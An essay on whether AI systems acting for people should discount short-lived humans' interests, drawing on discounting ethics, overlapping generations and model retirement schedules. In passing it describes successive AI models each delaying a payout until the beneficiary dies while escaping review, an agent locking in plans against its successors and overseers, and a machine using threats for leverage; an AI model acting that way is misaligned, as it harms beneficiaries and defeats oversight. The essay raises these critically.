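# Should AI systems discount the interests of short-lived humans?

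## What would it mean for an AI system to discount short-lived people?

An AI system may act for people who will die long before its goal expires. To discount their interests would be to give those interests less weight than the interests of people and institutions that will still exist in a century. Whether an AI system should do this is an ethical question as well as an engineering one, and few authors have addressed it directly. Most of the relevant arguments come from older debates among economists and philosophers about how to value future benefits, and among lawyers about trusts and companies that outlive their founders.

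Suppose an AI system manages a family fund with three beneficiaries: a woman of 80, her granddaughter of 20, and a charitable foundation with no end date. According to the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on 2023 death rates, a woman of 80 has on average 9.8 years left and a woman of 20 has 61.7. This year the system can spend $100,000 in one of three ways, or keep the money in the fund and decide later. Home care would give the grandmother 12 units of well-being, all within the year (the unit is invented, and only the comparisons matter). A training course would give the granddaughter half a unit a year for the rest of her life, or about 31 units. A gift to the foundation's endowment would stay invested for 30 years and then pay for a project worth 25 units to the people it helps.

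### Four meanings

At least four policies could go by the name of "discounting the short-lived". They lead to four different decisions.

| Policy | Care for grandmother | Course for granddaughter | Gift to foundation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less weight for later benefits (5 per cent a year) | 12 | 9.5 | 5.6 | Pay for the care |
| Less weight per unit for shorter lives (½, 1 and 2) | 6 | 31 | 50 | Endow the foundation |
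| Equal weight, unequal stakes | 12 | 31 | 25 | Pay for the course |
| Waiting until a claim lapses | – | – | – | Hold the money |

Economists call the first of these policies pure time preference: well-being counts for less only because it comes later. They write its yearly rate as δ. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a philosopher's survey that appeared in 2017 as *Discounting for Public Policy*, defines the underlying terms through a simple trade. Suppose a project costs k units today and yields one unit t years from now. The largest k at which the project still breaks even is the discount factor for that date. The discount rate is the speed at which the factor falls from year to year, and if the rate r is constant, the factor is

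R = exp(−rt).

At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 10 years away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight and a benefit 100 years away about 37 per cent. At 3 per cent, the benefit 100 years away keeps only 5 per cent. In the fund example, a rate of 5 per cent cuts the foundation's 25 units to 25 × exp(−1.5), or 5.6. The granddaughter's 31 units fall to 9.5, since most of them lie decades ahead. The grandmother's care loses almost no value and now ranks first. So the most familiar kind of discounting favours the short-lived person here, because her benefits come soon.

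The rate δ applies to well-being and is easy to confuse with the discount rates that governments apply to money. Those are usually higher, because people expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will do less for them. Greaves compares several published figures, including the 1.4 per cent that the economist Nicholas Stern used for climate change in 2007. Of that, 0.1 per cent is for pure time preference and 1.3 per cent is for growing wealth.

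Lifespan weighting applies the discount to the person. The system multiplies each beneficiary's units by a number that depends on how long that beneficiary will last. Here the number is a half for the grandmother, one for the granddaughter and two for the foundation. These numbers are arbitrary, and the weighting could also favour short lives. With these numbers the foundation's gift ranks first, although it produces fewer units than the course. That result is odd because a foundation has no well-being of its own. The 25 units belong to the people it will help, who will live about as long as anybody else, and the foundation's longevity seems a poor reason to count them double. A system that treats every name on the account as a party with a lifespan could easily make this mistake.

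The grandmother can also come last when nobody has given her a lower weight. If every unit counts the same, whenever it comes and whoever receives it, the course beats the care by 31 to 12, because the granddaughter has about six times as many years to use what she gains. Her stake is larger, where a stake is everything a person stands to gain or lose from a choice, added up over all the time it affects them. A benefit that lasts equally long for both women shows how this differs from lifespan weighting. Suppose the granddaughter has an accident and needs the same year of home care, worth the same 12 units. The two women then tie under equal weighting, but the granddaughter still comes first under lifespan weighting, by 12 to 6.

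An AI system can discount short-lived people by waiting, even if it gives everyone's interests equal weight. If it keeps the money invested until the grandmother dies, her claim ends with her. The risk depends on her hazard rate, the yearly chance that she dies, which is 4.1 per cent for a woman of 80 and 0.04 per cent for a woman of 20. Because the rate climbs with age, the first-year figure understates the risk of a longer delay. A steady 4.1 per cent would leave about 66 of every 100 women of 80 alive at 90, but on the Social Security Administration's figures only 47 are. A ten-year delay therefore ends the grandmother's claim more often than not, while the granddaughter's survives in more than 99 cases out of 100.

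Suppose the fund earns 5 per cent a year and money does good in proportion to its amount. If the system acted for the grandmother alone, a year's delay would multiply her expected benefit by 1.05 × 0.959, which is barely more than one. The product would drop below one when she turned 82, and the system ought to pay her then. With three beneficiaries, though, the money stays in the fund when she dies, so the other two get the whole 5 per cent and the accounts don't show her death as a loss.

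A hazard rate lowers the expected value of a later benefit just as a discount rate does, and people often confuse the two. Pure time preference gives less weight to a later benefit even if it is certain to arrive, whereas a hazard rate accounts for the chance that nobody will be there to receive it. Hazard also varies between recipients. *Temporal discounting*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example of a person who might apply a lower rate to helping others than to helping themselves, because some other people are more likely to be around in 60 years. Similarly, the fund's manager can apply a high rate to money promised to the grandmother and a much lower one to money promised to the granddaughter without caring any less about either.

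The value function that Greaves describes as standard in the discounting literature helps to keep all this apart. Split into separate years, it reads

V = Σₜ Δ(t) · Σᵢ w(i, t).

In the standard formula, one adds up the well-being w of every person i alive in year t, multiplies the total by that year's discount factor Δ(t), and sums the results over all years. Pure time preference is a choice of Δ, which applies equally to everyone alive in a given year. Lifespan weighting would need an extra factor for each person, which the formula does not have. Short-lived people have a smaller stake because their well-being is counted in fewer years. If a payment is delayed until after a person's death, it falls in a year when that person is no longer counted.

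The AI research closest to this question also weights outcomes by when they occur or by how patient people are. In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a language model votes on a person's behalf as a trustee would. In one version, it estimates how each option would affect the voter in the short term and in the long term, and the researchers combine the two as α × short-term utility + (1 − α) × long-term utility. The formula has no term for the years the voter has left, so they can affect the result only through the model's estimates. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, and Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, study one agent that serves several principals (the people or bodies it acts for) whose discount factors may differ. These discount factors measure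 patience rather than remaining lifespan, and a patient person may have only a year to live.

### Who is the long-lived party?

In the fund, the foundation is the party that lasts. In other cases it could be the agent itself, but that alone gives no reason to weigh anyone's interests differently, just as a bank that will still exist in 2150 has no extra claim on its customers' savings. The agent's long life may, however, change how patient it is. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports an argument by Puaschunder that a data fiduciary, an agent bound to use people's data in their interest, may have a duty to correct their inconsistent choices over time and even to be more patient than they are. That seems helpful for a young person who never gets round to saving, but for a woman of 80 the extra patience could be an error about how much time she has. A system also can't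 read the right degree of patience directly from her behaviour. The same paper points out that when a program infers what someone wants from their choices, the designer has to assume or fit the discount rate.

The grandmother's interests may compete with those of a beneficiary that will outlast her, such as an institution, a person whose life medicine has greatly extended, or perhaps one day a digital mind with interests of its own. The dispute is then about what is fair between them.

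In other cases, only the system's goal may outlast the people it serves. The goal "make the fund grow" has no end date, even if every beneficiary is 80. A goal has no well-being and so no stake in the outcome, but if designers score the system on the size of the fund, it scores higher each time it delays a payment.

An agent's horizon, or how far ahead it looks, is a setting that need not match how long the agent lasts, so a designer can make an agent with one year to run plan for a century. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in its mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The designer can set the horizon equal to the agent's lifetime, where that is known, or can shrink later rewards so that good results do not come too late. A third option is to let the horizon grow as the agent ages, which has some appeal,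 according to the paper, because people who are k years old seem seldom to plan more than about k years ahead.

### How long AI models stay in service

Humans tend to outlast the AI models now in use, although it is natural to picture the AI system as ageless and the humans as short-lived. Some of the philosophical literature starts from that picture. For instance, *Synthesizing Methuselah* asks whether designers should build ageing into an artificial general intelligence.

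As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1 as retired on August 5, 2026, exactly one year after the date in the model's name. By the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months and Claude 3 Haiku a little over two years. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months, and two 2024 versions of GPT-4o in January 2027. Google Cloud withdrew both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly one year after their release. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available ones. At this pace, the grandmother, with nearly ten years ahead of her, can expect four to ten models to manage her money in turn.

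A retired model does not have to be destroyed. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A model cannot manage a fund while its weights are only in storage. Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to their number, but a retired model can still remain in use. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired this model, released in March 2024, on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers.

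Mostly, the things surrounding the model carry on from year to year. The fund has a written mandate and a record of past decisions, and both can pass to the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI recommend a replacement for the models they retire. Google offers names that automatically point to the latest stable version of a model, so a program that uses one can move to a successor without anyone editing it. The company that runs the service may or may not last for decades.

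A series of short-lived models can therefore also cause a long wait. Suppose each model compares paying the grandmother now with holding the money for one more year, and holds it because it would earn a 5 per cent return. No single model delays payment for longer than its own year or two in service, but together they may delay it until she dies. A check on any one model's decisions would show only a short and quite defensible delay. To find the policy, one would have to read the mandate and ask who keeps it in force each time the model changes.

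## Does an interest matter less because it lies in the future?

Suppose the family fund's mandate required every model managing it to give well-being 1.5 per cent less weight for each year of delay. The granddaughter's well-being at 70, fifty years from now, would then count for less than half as much as her grandmother's today. Economists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether any such rate is justified. Hardly any of them had AI in mind, and some of their arguments may not hold for an agent that has no children, no vote and perhaps no natural death.

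### The parts of a discount rate

Most economists start from the formula

r = δ + ηg.

The formula is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save, and later economists derived the formula from his equations. In the formula, r is the discount rate for consumption, meaning goods and services or the money to buy them, δ is pure time preference, and g is the yearly percentage growth in consumption per person. The symbol η measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When someone's consumption rises by 1 per cent, the well-being they get from one more dollar falls by about η per cent.

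The two terms are added because the value of an extra dollar in a future year is the weight of well-being in that year multiplied by the well-being the dollar buys. The weight falls at δ per cent a year. The well-being an extra dollar buys falls at ηg per cent a year, because consumption grows by g per cent a year and each 1 per cent of growth takes η per cent off that well-being. The product of the two therefore falls at the sum of their rates.

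To put a number on η, Greaves uses the economist Anthony Atkinson's image of a leaky bucket. Someone with £50,000 gives money to someone with £20,000, and some of it leaks away. A person who thinks the transfer worthwhile until 60 per cent has leaked away is committed to an η of 1, which means a dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. So if the granddaughter will be twice as rich at 70 as she is at 20, the system should count a dollar paid to her at 70 as half a dollar paid to her at 20, even if it gives her old age the same weight as her youth. But if the grandmother is using up her savings and gets poorer each year, g is negative for her and a later dollar counts for more.

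Different values of δ, η and g lay behind a dispute over climate change. Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a δ of 0.1 per cent and an overall rate of 1.4 per cent. William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, used a δ of 1.5 per cent and an overall rate of 5.5 per cent, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A dollar of damage a century away counts for about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and about 0.4 cents at Nordhaus's. Stern called for immediate action, while Nordhaus called for a gradual start. Pure time preference explains only about a third of the gap between their rates, and the growth term explains the rest. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ and changed nothing else, the same dollar of damage would still have counted for only about 1.7 cents.

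Stern's 0.1 per cent is a hazard rate, the yearly chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate change. Stern's pure time preference is zero. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, point out that such a rate should cover only background risk. If a decision itself makes extinction more likely, the resulting loss of well-being should count in full when that decision is compared with others. A designer who gave an AI system a 0.1 per cent discount rate to represent mild impatience would be using a twenty-year-old guess about extinction.

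Investment returns also make later benefits look smaller. In an example from the Cato Institute's article, spending $10 trillion now would prevent $100 trillion of damage in 100 years. Invested at 3 per cent, the $10 trillion would grow to more than $190 trillion, more than enough to compensate the victims. At 2 per cent it would reach only about $70 trillion, so prevention would be the better use of the money. The victims matter equally in both cases. As Greaves explains, the rate of return shows only whether a project beats other investments, while the Ramsey formula shows whether it beats spending the money today. The comparison with other investments also becomes less reliable over a century, because nobody sells a safe asset that lasts that long.

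None of this affects δ itself. Cowen (2001), in *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?*, classes the adjustment for uncertain benefits as discounting for risk and the adjustment for richer recipients as discounting for wealth. The philosopher Derek Parfit wanted to abandon the single rate and count such factors directly, because remoteness in time matches them only roughly.

Parfit's advice suits an AI system, since a system can estimate the grandmother's chance of surviving the year, the granddaughter's likely income and the fund's return each time it decides. A fixed rate that combines all three will be wrong when any of them changes. Averages also conceal differences between people. Parfit objected that some future people will be worse off than anyone helping them today, and that the wealth of their contemporaries is no reason to discount them. Beard and Kaczmarek reply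 that those rich contemporaries may be the ones who should help. That is a fair point about who should help, but the manager of a family fund can usually find out whether the granddaughter herself is rich.

### The case for zero

The main argument for a δ of zero is that the weight of a benefit depends on such things as its size and how much the recipient needs or deserves it, but not on its date. Equal benefits at different dates therefore deserve equal weight. Greaves gives the example of curing a headache. If the person, the pain and the circumstances are the same, it is hard to see how the value of the cure could depend on the year. Henry Sidgwick took this view in the nineteenth century. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination, and the economist Arthur Pigou attributed it to a faulty "telescopic faculty". More recently,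 the philosopher Simon Caney has compared discrimination by date with discrimination by race or gender. One need not be a utilitarian to reject pure time preference, as John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism, did.

Ramsey may have been less certain than his famous phrase suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another text in which he described his picture of the world as "drawn in perspective and not like a model to scale". He wrote that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this at compound discount was almost nothing.

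Cowen and Parfit pointed out that under compound discounting at any positive rate, one life today outweighs a million later lives if the gap is long enough. At 1 per cent a year, the gap is about 1,400 years. They asked readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted more dessert. A system that chooses sites for nuclear waste could face a choice on that scale, though a family fund may never do so.

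Cowen also derived a zero rate from the Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. In Greaves's version, a woman called Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next century, and everyone else fares the same either way, so the later life is the better outcome by the Pareto principle. If the earlier life contains 100 units of well-being and the later one 110, a δ of 1 per cent reduces the 110 to about 40 over a hundred years. Someone who discounts at that rate therefore ranks the earlier life first, although it is better for nobody.

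One may doubt whether Sarah could exist in either century, since a woman born a hundred years later would have different parents. The case would be more realistic for a digital mind, if one ever had interests, because its owners could store it and start it at either date. They would then have to decide whether a better life counts for less because it starts later. *Equity between overlapping generations*, a note by the economist John Quiggin, derives a zero discount rate from the equal treatment of people who are alive at the same time, without imagining anyone who could live in either century.

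A third argument concerns regret. If a positive δ also applied to the past, deaths long ago would be worse than deaths today, which seems absurd. If it applies only to the future, an agent's judgements will shift as time passes. Greaves imagines a man called Ben, who gives a doughnut 60 per cent less weight for each day it is delayed but counts past and present doughnuts equally. On Monday, Ben must choose between one doughnut on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. He chooses the one on Tuesday, because it is worth 0.4 to him and the two on Wednesday are worth only 0.32. By Wednesday both dates are past or present, and he wishes he had chosen two, as he could have predicted on Monday.

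The same thing could happen in the fund's records. At a 5 per cent discount rate, a system would choose 10 units for the granddaughter in 2036 over 15 units in 2046, and the model reviewing the file in 2046 would count five units as lost. This seems to me the weakest of the three arguments, though.

It shows only that a discounter can foresee regret. Greaves notes that this is arguably less serious than foreseeable backtracking, where an agent adopts a plan it knows it will later try to reverse.

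None of these arguments depends on the agent being human, so if they are sound, they also apply to software that weighs other people's interests.

### Partiality towards those who are near

Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and few people think this insults the strangers. Kenneth Arrow and other economists have defended a positive δ as a similar permitted partiality towards people who are near in time. (They have also argued that a zero rate would demand excessive sacrifice from the living, and that sums over an endless future may not converge.) Critics answer that parents may favour their own children while accepting that all children's well-being is equally valuable. They think we should state the permission separately and keep the measure of value impartial.

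Part of this dispute concerns what the economists' formula represents. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that philosophers have attributed to economists a commitment they need not accept. An economist may use Ramsey's mathematics without his utilitarianism, and the formula's total may then rank what a particular society has reason to do, given its loyalties. Kelleher concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances, although he also sets out a further objection that would be decisive if sound. The ambiguity matters for software because an engineer who finds a δ of 1 per cent in a system's objective can't tell from the number whether it expresses a view about value or the loyalties of one client, and may reuse it for a client with different loyalties.

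Mogensen (2022) gives the fullest defence of partiality between generations in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*. He accepts Caney's point that when people live doesn't lower their moral status, but replies that partiality never required this. He cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower status. He calls his proposal discounting for kinship. Our ties weaken with each generation, from our children to our grandchildren and onwards, so time is only a proxy for distance in the family tree.

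Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm, so kinship could not justify discounting a future disaster. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because most people think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger.

Parfit's other objection was that the discount rate would have to fall towards zero. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, and that basic concern remains when the addition has faded. A remote descendant should therefore never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this and calculates that a constant rate of 1.5 per cent would cut the weight of people 500 years from now to 1/1,710. That would be acceptable only to someone who valued one member of their own group above 1,710 living strangers. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500, which it would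 do after about 420 years at a constant 1.5 per cent.

A discount rate that falls over time leads to changes of plan. Ramsey saw this in 1928, and used a constant rate because otherwise people alive in 2000 would weigh the years 2000 and 2050 differently from people alive in his own day. Mogensen replies that a society consists of different people at different times, and has no more duty to be consistent than two people with different beliefs. This reply is less convincing for an AI system that manages a fund for a century under one mandate, since it would be reversing its own plans. It is more convincing if the system adopts the loyalties of the people it acts for, because by 2126 those will be different people with different grandchildren.

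An AI system has no kin of its own, but it may be able to borrow the loyalties of the people it acts for. Human agents often do something similar, as when a trustee favours the children of the person who set up the trust. An example from Mogensen shows how this might work for several principals at once. Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger called Zoya are drowning. The two mothers can save two people, but only if they act together. Neither mother has a reason to prefer the other's child to Zoya, yet together they have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. A rescue system acting for both mothers would presumably save the same two.

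Mogensen extends this reasoning to "the world community now", which has no strangers and whose children are the whole next generation. By analogy, an AI system that served all of humanity could favour nearer generations, but one that served a single family could not apply the same discount to outsiders. Many people in rich countries are equally unrelated to the poor of today and the poor of 2100, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer either. In the case of the fund, kinship might justify putting the granddaughter ahead of the people the foundation helps, but it would reduce the weight of those people's interests by the same amount whether the foundation helped them this year or in 30 years.

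There is a further limit on borrowing. Mogensen thinks that people are permitted, but not required, to put themselves before their descendants. The choice is therefore the grandmother's, and an AI system would have to ask her. If she would rather pay for the course than for her own care, a system that favoured her by default would override the relationship it was meant to respect.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the bolder view that nearness in time itself strengthens some duties, whether or not the people are related. In his example, someone trapped for life in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people with whom Lloyd discussed the case would save the 5,000. A pure rate of about 0.26 per cent a year is enough to favour that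 choice, so the intuition, if sound, supports only a small δ. The intuition may also reflect a judgement about risk, since somebody else might find a way to stop the second missile within seventy years.

Lloyd explains the intuition through what he calls regions of moral concern. An agent's region contains everything the agent could still causally affect. Two agents who live at nearly the same time have almost the same region, so they share the burden of nearly the same moral problems. Lloyd thinks this could create a special obligation between them, as friendship does. His argument depends mostly on the step from shared problems to stronger duties, and he admits that a full defence would need a general theory of special obligations.

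Lloyd's account could apply directly to an AI system if the system counted as a moral agent. But the region depends on when the agent acts, not on how long it will last. A system that will run for a thousand years has the same region today as one that will be shut down tomorrow, so Lloyd's account doesn't permit it to care less about an 80-year-old.

Like Mogensen, Lloyd thinks that the weight of later people should level off above zero, because otherwise one life today would outweigh a billion lives far enough in the future. This can make an agent's preferences reverse over time. In an invented example, the weight starts at 1 and falls at 5 per cent a year towards a floor of one fifth. Today, the agent would rather save 150 people in 130 years than 100 people in 100 years, by about 30 to 21. A century later, when the 100 are in immediate danger and the 150 will be in danger in thirty years,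 it prefers to save the 100, by 100 to 57. Lloyd accepts such reversals, and also accepts that the agent would have some moral reason to commit itself now so that it could not switch later. In a person this may be harmless. An AI system that discounted in the same way would have a reason to lock in today's plan against its successors and the people who oversee them, which is a strong practical argument against building it that way.

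### Should an agent follow its principals' impatience?

Another defence of a positive discount rate appeals to democracy. It holds that a government should act on its citizens' preferences, and that since citizens discount the future, the government should too. Nordhaus complained that Stern had taken the "lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and put his own ethics in place of the public's.

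Greaves describes the older disagreement behind this complaint. Pigou called the state a "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens", with a duty to protect the unborn from the impatience of the living. In 1963, the economist Stephen Marglin disagreed, writing that he wanted the government's welfare function to represent "only the preferences of present individuals". On his view, the unborn count only as far as living people care about them.

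Marglin's position is harder to apply to an agent with no end date, because the present individuals keep changing. A system that started in 2026 would answer in 2090 to people who had no say in 2026 and who might bear the consequences of its earlier spending. Under Pigou's rule, it would have had obligations to them from the start. Which rule fits depends on the system's job. A shopping assistant can reasonably act for its user alone, but a system that manages a pension scheme or a water supply also has to consider future members or residents.

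Greaves also reports several objections to the democratic argument. People's impatience about their own lives is not evidence of how they would weigh other people's lives. If that impatience is irrational, a government that cares about its citizens may have good reason not to copy it. Finally, a report such as Stern's contributes to democratic debate, and voters and politicians can still reject the report.

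Lloyd collects evidence that supports the distinction between one's own future and other people's. One survey found that respondents who were more impatient about their own affairs were, if anything, less inclined to discount in public policy, and another found no correlation. An AI system that inferred a social discount rate from its users' spending habits would therefore be measuring their personal impatience rather than how much they would discount in public policy.

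An AI system that asked people how much they discount future lives could get different answers from the same people, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and a death from pollution in 100 years were "equally bad", which implies a discount rate of zero. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual rate of about 1.2 per cent.

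Following the government's official discount rate would bring a different kind of instability. The official US estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide was $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. The Cato Institute's article attributes much of this variation to changes in the discount rate. In January 2025 an executive order directed agencies to stop considering such estimates. An AI system that tracked these figures would have reversed some of its long-term plans with each administration.

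### Dropping or matching

Contributors to online forums about AI have long disagreed over whether a machine should discount the future as humans do. Those who think it shouldn't argue that people discount partly because they may die before a benefit arrives, and because they can't predict or influence distant events well. They argue that a machine that doesn't age and can plan far ahead has less reason to discount, and that it can assess any remaining uncertainty case by case instead of applying a fixed preference for the present.

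This argument is persuasive about δ, but an AI system could misapply it by also removing the hazard rate because its own survival is secure. The hazard rate should reflect the risk to the person who receives the benefit. The grandmother is no more likely to survive the year because software that never wears out manages her money, so a system that made this mistake would wait too long to pay her.

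The argument for matching a machine's discount rate to people's is about bargaining power. If the machine cared less about people's future than they did, it could threaten them with a disaster that mattered little to it. If it was much more patient than they were, it could hold out and make them wait for something they badly wanted now. Equal rates would remove both kinds of leverage. But this assumes that the machine wants something from people enough to threaten them for it. In that case, the main problem is the conflict of goals, and adjusting the discount rate would do little to solve it.

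Dropping and matching are also partly compatible. A system with no impatience of its own can still give an impatient person what they want when they want it, because it cares about that person's preferences. Difficulties start when it uses one person's impatience to decide how much their interests count relative to somebody else's.

In an example from Cowen, a government in 2000 must choose between two policies that both pay off in 2020. Old-age insurance would bring 110 units to someone already alive, and safe disposal of nuclear waste would bring 100 units to someone who will be born in 2010. Nobody waits for anything before they are born, so a government that discounts benefits for the time people wait would discount the unborn person's benefit for ten years and the living person's for twenty. At 2 per cent a year, the 100 units are then worth about 82 and the 110 units about 74, so the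 government chooses the smaller benefit. A week before the payment, with both people alive and waiting, it would wish it had chosen the larger one. Cowen concludes that the discount rate must be the same within lives and between them, and that the most plausible rate is zero.

An AI system could also avoid the mistake by treating the two kinds of choice separately. If the grandmother would rather have 10 units this year than 12 next year, and understands what she is giving up, the system can give her the 10 units this year. If the system has to choose between 110 units for her and 100 for a great-grandchild in the same later year, it should compare 110 with 100 and ignore how long either of them has been waiting.

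## What does a discount rate do to people who are alive at the same time?

The grandmother and the great-grandchild in the last example would both be alive when the benefit arrived. Debates about discounting tend to overlook such cases because they treat present and future generations as if they never overlapped. Many children alive today will still be alive in 2100, alongside people who can expect to live to 2200. Quiggin's *Equity between overlapping generations* starts from this fact and concludes, awkwardly for anyone who discounts, that a rate giving less weight to future generations must also give less weight to younger people who are already alive.

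Suppose the discount rate is 3 per cent a year and generations are 25 years apart. The lifetime well-being of people over 50 then counts about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's, even though all three generations may be alive at the same time. In the family fund, the grandmother is sixty years older than her granddaughter, so her life would count about six times as much.

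The standard formula gives everyone alive in a given year the same discount factor, so if both women receive 10 units this year, the two benefits count equally at any δ. But the granddaughter's benefits count for less when we compare the women at the same age. Ten units received at age 80 reach the grandmother in 2026 but the granddaughter in 2086, when they count for less than two. The same happens at every other age, so the granddaughter's whole life counts for about a sixth as much as her grandmother's.

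### Quiggin's theorem

Quiggin proves that equal treatment of the living rules this out. In the model, everyone lives for two periods, youth and old age, and the proof needs four premises. The first is the Pareto principle, applied to each person's lifetime well-being. The second is transitivity, which allows comparisons to be chained together. The third is independence, which means that people whose lives are the same in both outcomes don't affect the ranking. The fourth, which Quiggin calls crucial, is utilitarianism within periods. Under this premise, an outcome is better if total well-being is higher among the people alive in some period and no lower in any other period.

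Suppose 10 units move from Anna's youth in period 1 to Beth's old age in period 3, by way of period 2, when Anna is old and Beth is young. Moving them from Anna's youth to her old age leaves her lifetime total unchanged, so the outcome is just as good by the Pareto principle. Passing them from Anna to Beth in period 2 leaves that period's total unchanged, so the outcome is again just as good. Likewise, moving them from Beth's youth to her old age makes no difference. By transitivity, 10 units in period 1 are worth 10 units in period 3, and by independence, other people don't affect this comparison. The same steps extend the result to later periods through Beth's child and later generations, so δ must be zero.

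In a 2012 blog post, *"Future generations" are already here*, Quiggin called this a knockdown argument against discounting future well-being. It is very strong if people are patient about their own lives, but otherwise a lot depends on the fourth premise. Suppose everyone counts a pleasant year in old age for half as much as the same year in youth. Quiggin measures well-being by what it adds to a person's own lifetime total, so an old woman's pleasant year counts half as much as a young woman's in the total for the period, and treating the living equally then means favouring the young.

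Quiggin accepts this. *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations* (2007), an early sketch of the argument, describes a policy that gives more weight to people's welfare when they are young than when they are old. Everyone is young once, so the policy does not have to favour any generation over another.

If the old woman's year and the young woman's year instead count the same in any given period, but each woman still halves the weight of her own later years, the discount rate returns, because each generation's youth then counts half as much as the youth of the generation before. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, therefore objects that Quiggin's result relies heavily on the assumption that people do not discount their own future.

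### Two rates instead of one

One discount rate applies within a life, between a person's earlier and later years, and another applies between generations, according to when people are born. Calvo and Obstfeld (1985), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, describe a planner that uses both. It discounts each person's well-being back to birth at the rate people apply to their own lives, then weights each generation at a rate it chooses. For people already alive, the planner can affect only their remaining years, but it discounts these back to birth too. Calvo and Obstfeld admit that this may look unnatural, since the planner's concern with these people starts today.

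They do it for time consistency, which means keeping to a plan unless new information arrives. Cowen's government came to regret choosing nuclear waste disposal over old-age insurance because it had discounted from the present for the living person and from birth for the unborn one. Calvo and Obstfeld prove that a planner who mixes starting points in this way will in general abandon its own plans. Treating everyone now alive as if they had just been born has the same defect unless the two rates are equal, even though it sounds egalitarian.

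Discounting each person's benefits from birth removes the reversal but puts older people at a disadvantage. Suppose the person who would receive the insurance was 40 in 2000 and would be 60 in 2020. At 2 per cent a year, that person's 110 units are worth about 33, while the younger person's 100 units are worth about 82. The government therefore prefers the smaller benefit both in 2000 and a week before the payment.

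A government could also, consistently, discount everyone's benefits from one fixed calendar date. This favours the insurance whatever the discount rate, because both benefits arrive in the same year. But Calvo and Obstfeld point out that discounting this way is equivalent to adding the rate within lives to the rate between generations, so people born later count for less.

Each new AI model may reset the date from which discounting starts. Suppose a model takes over the family fund in 2028 and discounts the living from that year and the unborn from birth. It may revise its predecessor's plans even if both models follow the same mandate and agree on every fact. A mandate that uses discount rates should therefore state the date from which they run.

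### Concern for the future at the expense of the old

Calvo and Obstfeld's *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (1988) shows that a planner of this kind can first decide how much everyone together should consume each year, and then divide each year's total among the people alive. Eden examines that division and finds that, under standard assumptions, caring more about future generations means caring less about the old.

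The argument is about money to spend rather than well-being, and the two women in the fund can illustrate it. At a social discount rate of 1.5 per cent, close to Stern's, $1 for an 80-year-old today is as good as $2.44 for an 80-year-old in 2086, when the granddaughter will be 80. If she can invest at 6 per cent, close to the market return that Nordhaus used, $1 today would grow to about $33 by 2086, so $2.44 then is worth only about 7 cents to her now. A dollar for the grandmother today is therefore only as good as 7 cents for the granddaughter today. Eden uses an approximation that makes it 6 cents, and concludes that $6 more for a 20-year-old is better than $100 more for an 80-year-old.

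The general formula, for people who live two periods, is

1 + rₛ = R × M.

Here rₛ is the social discount rate over one period. M is the amount for a young person that is as good as $1 for an old person, and R is the amount the young person would want in old age in place of $1 now. In the example, 2.44 is roughly 33 × 0.074.

If a dollar counts the same at every age, M is one. If a dollar for an old person counts the same in every generation, rₛ is zero. R must then also be one, but most people want some compensation for waiting. So a planner cannot simultaneously ignore people's ages, ignore their dates of birth and respect their choices about their own lives.

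How much this disadvantages the old depends heavily on the market return. Quiggin argued in the comments under the 2012 post that the right rate to use is the one on government bonds, and that it has averaged 1 to 2 per cent after inflation over the past hundred years. At 2 per cent instead of 6, $100 for the grandmother would be as good as $74 for the granddaughter, a much milder preference for the young.

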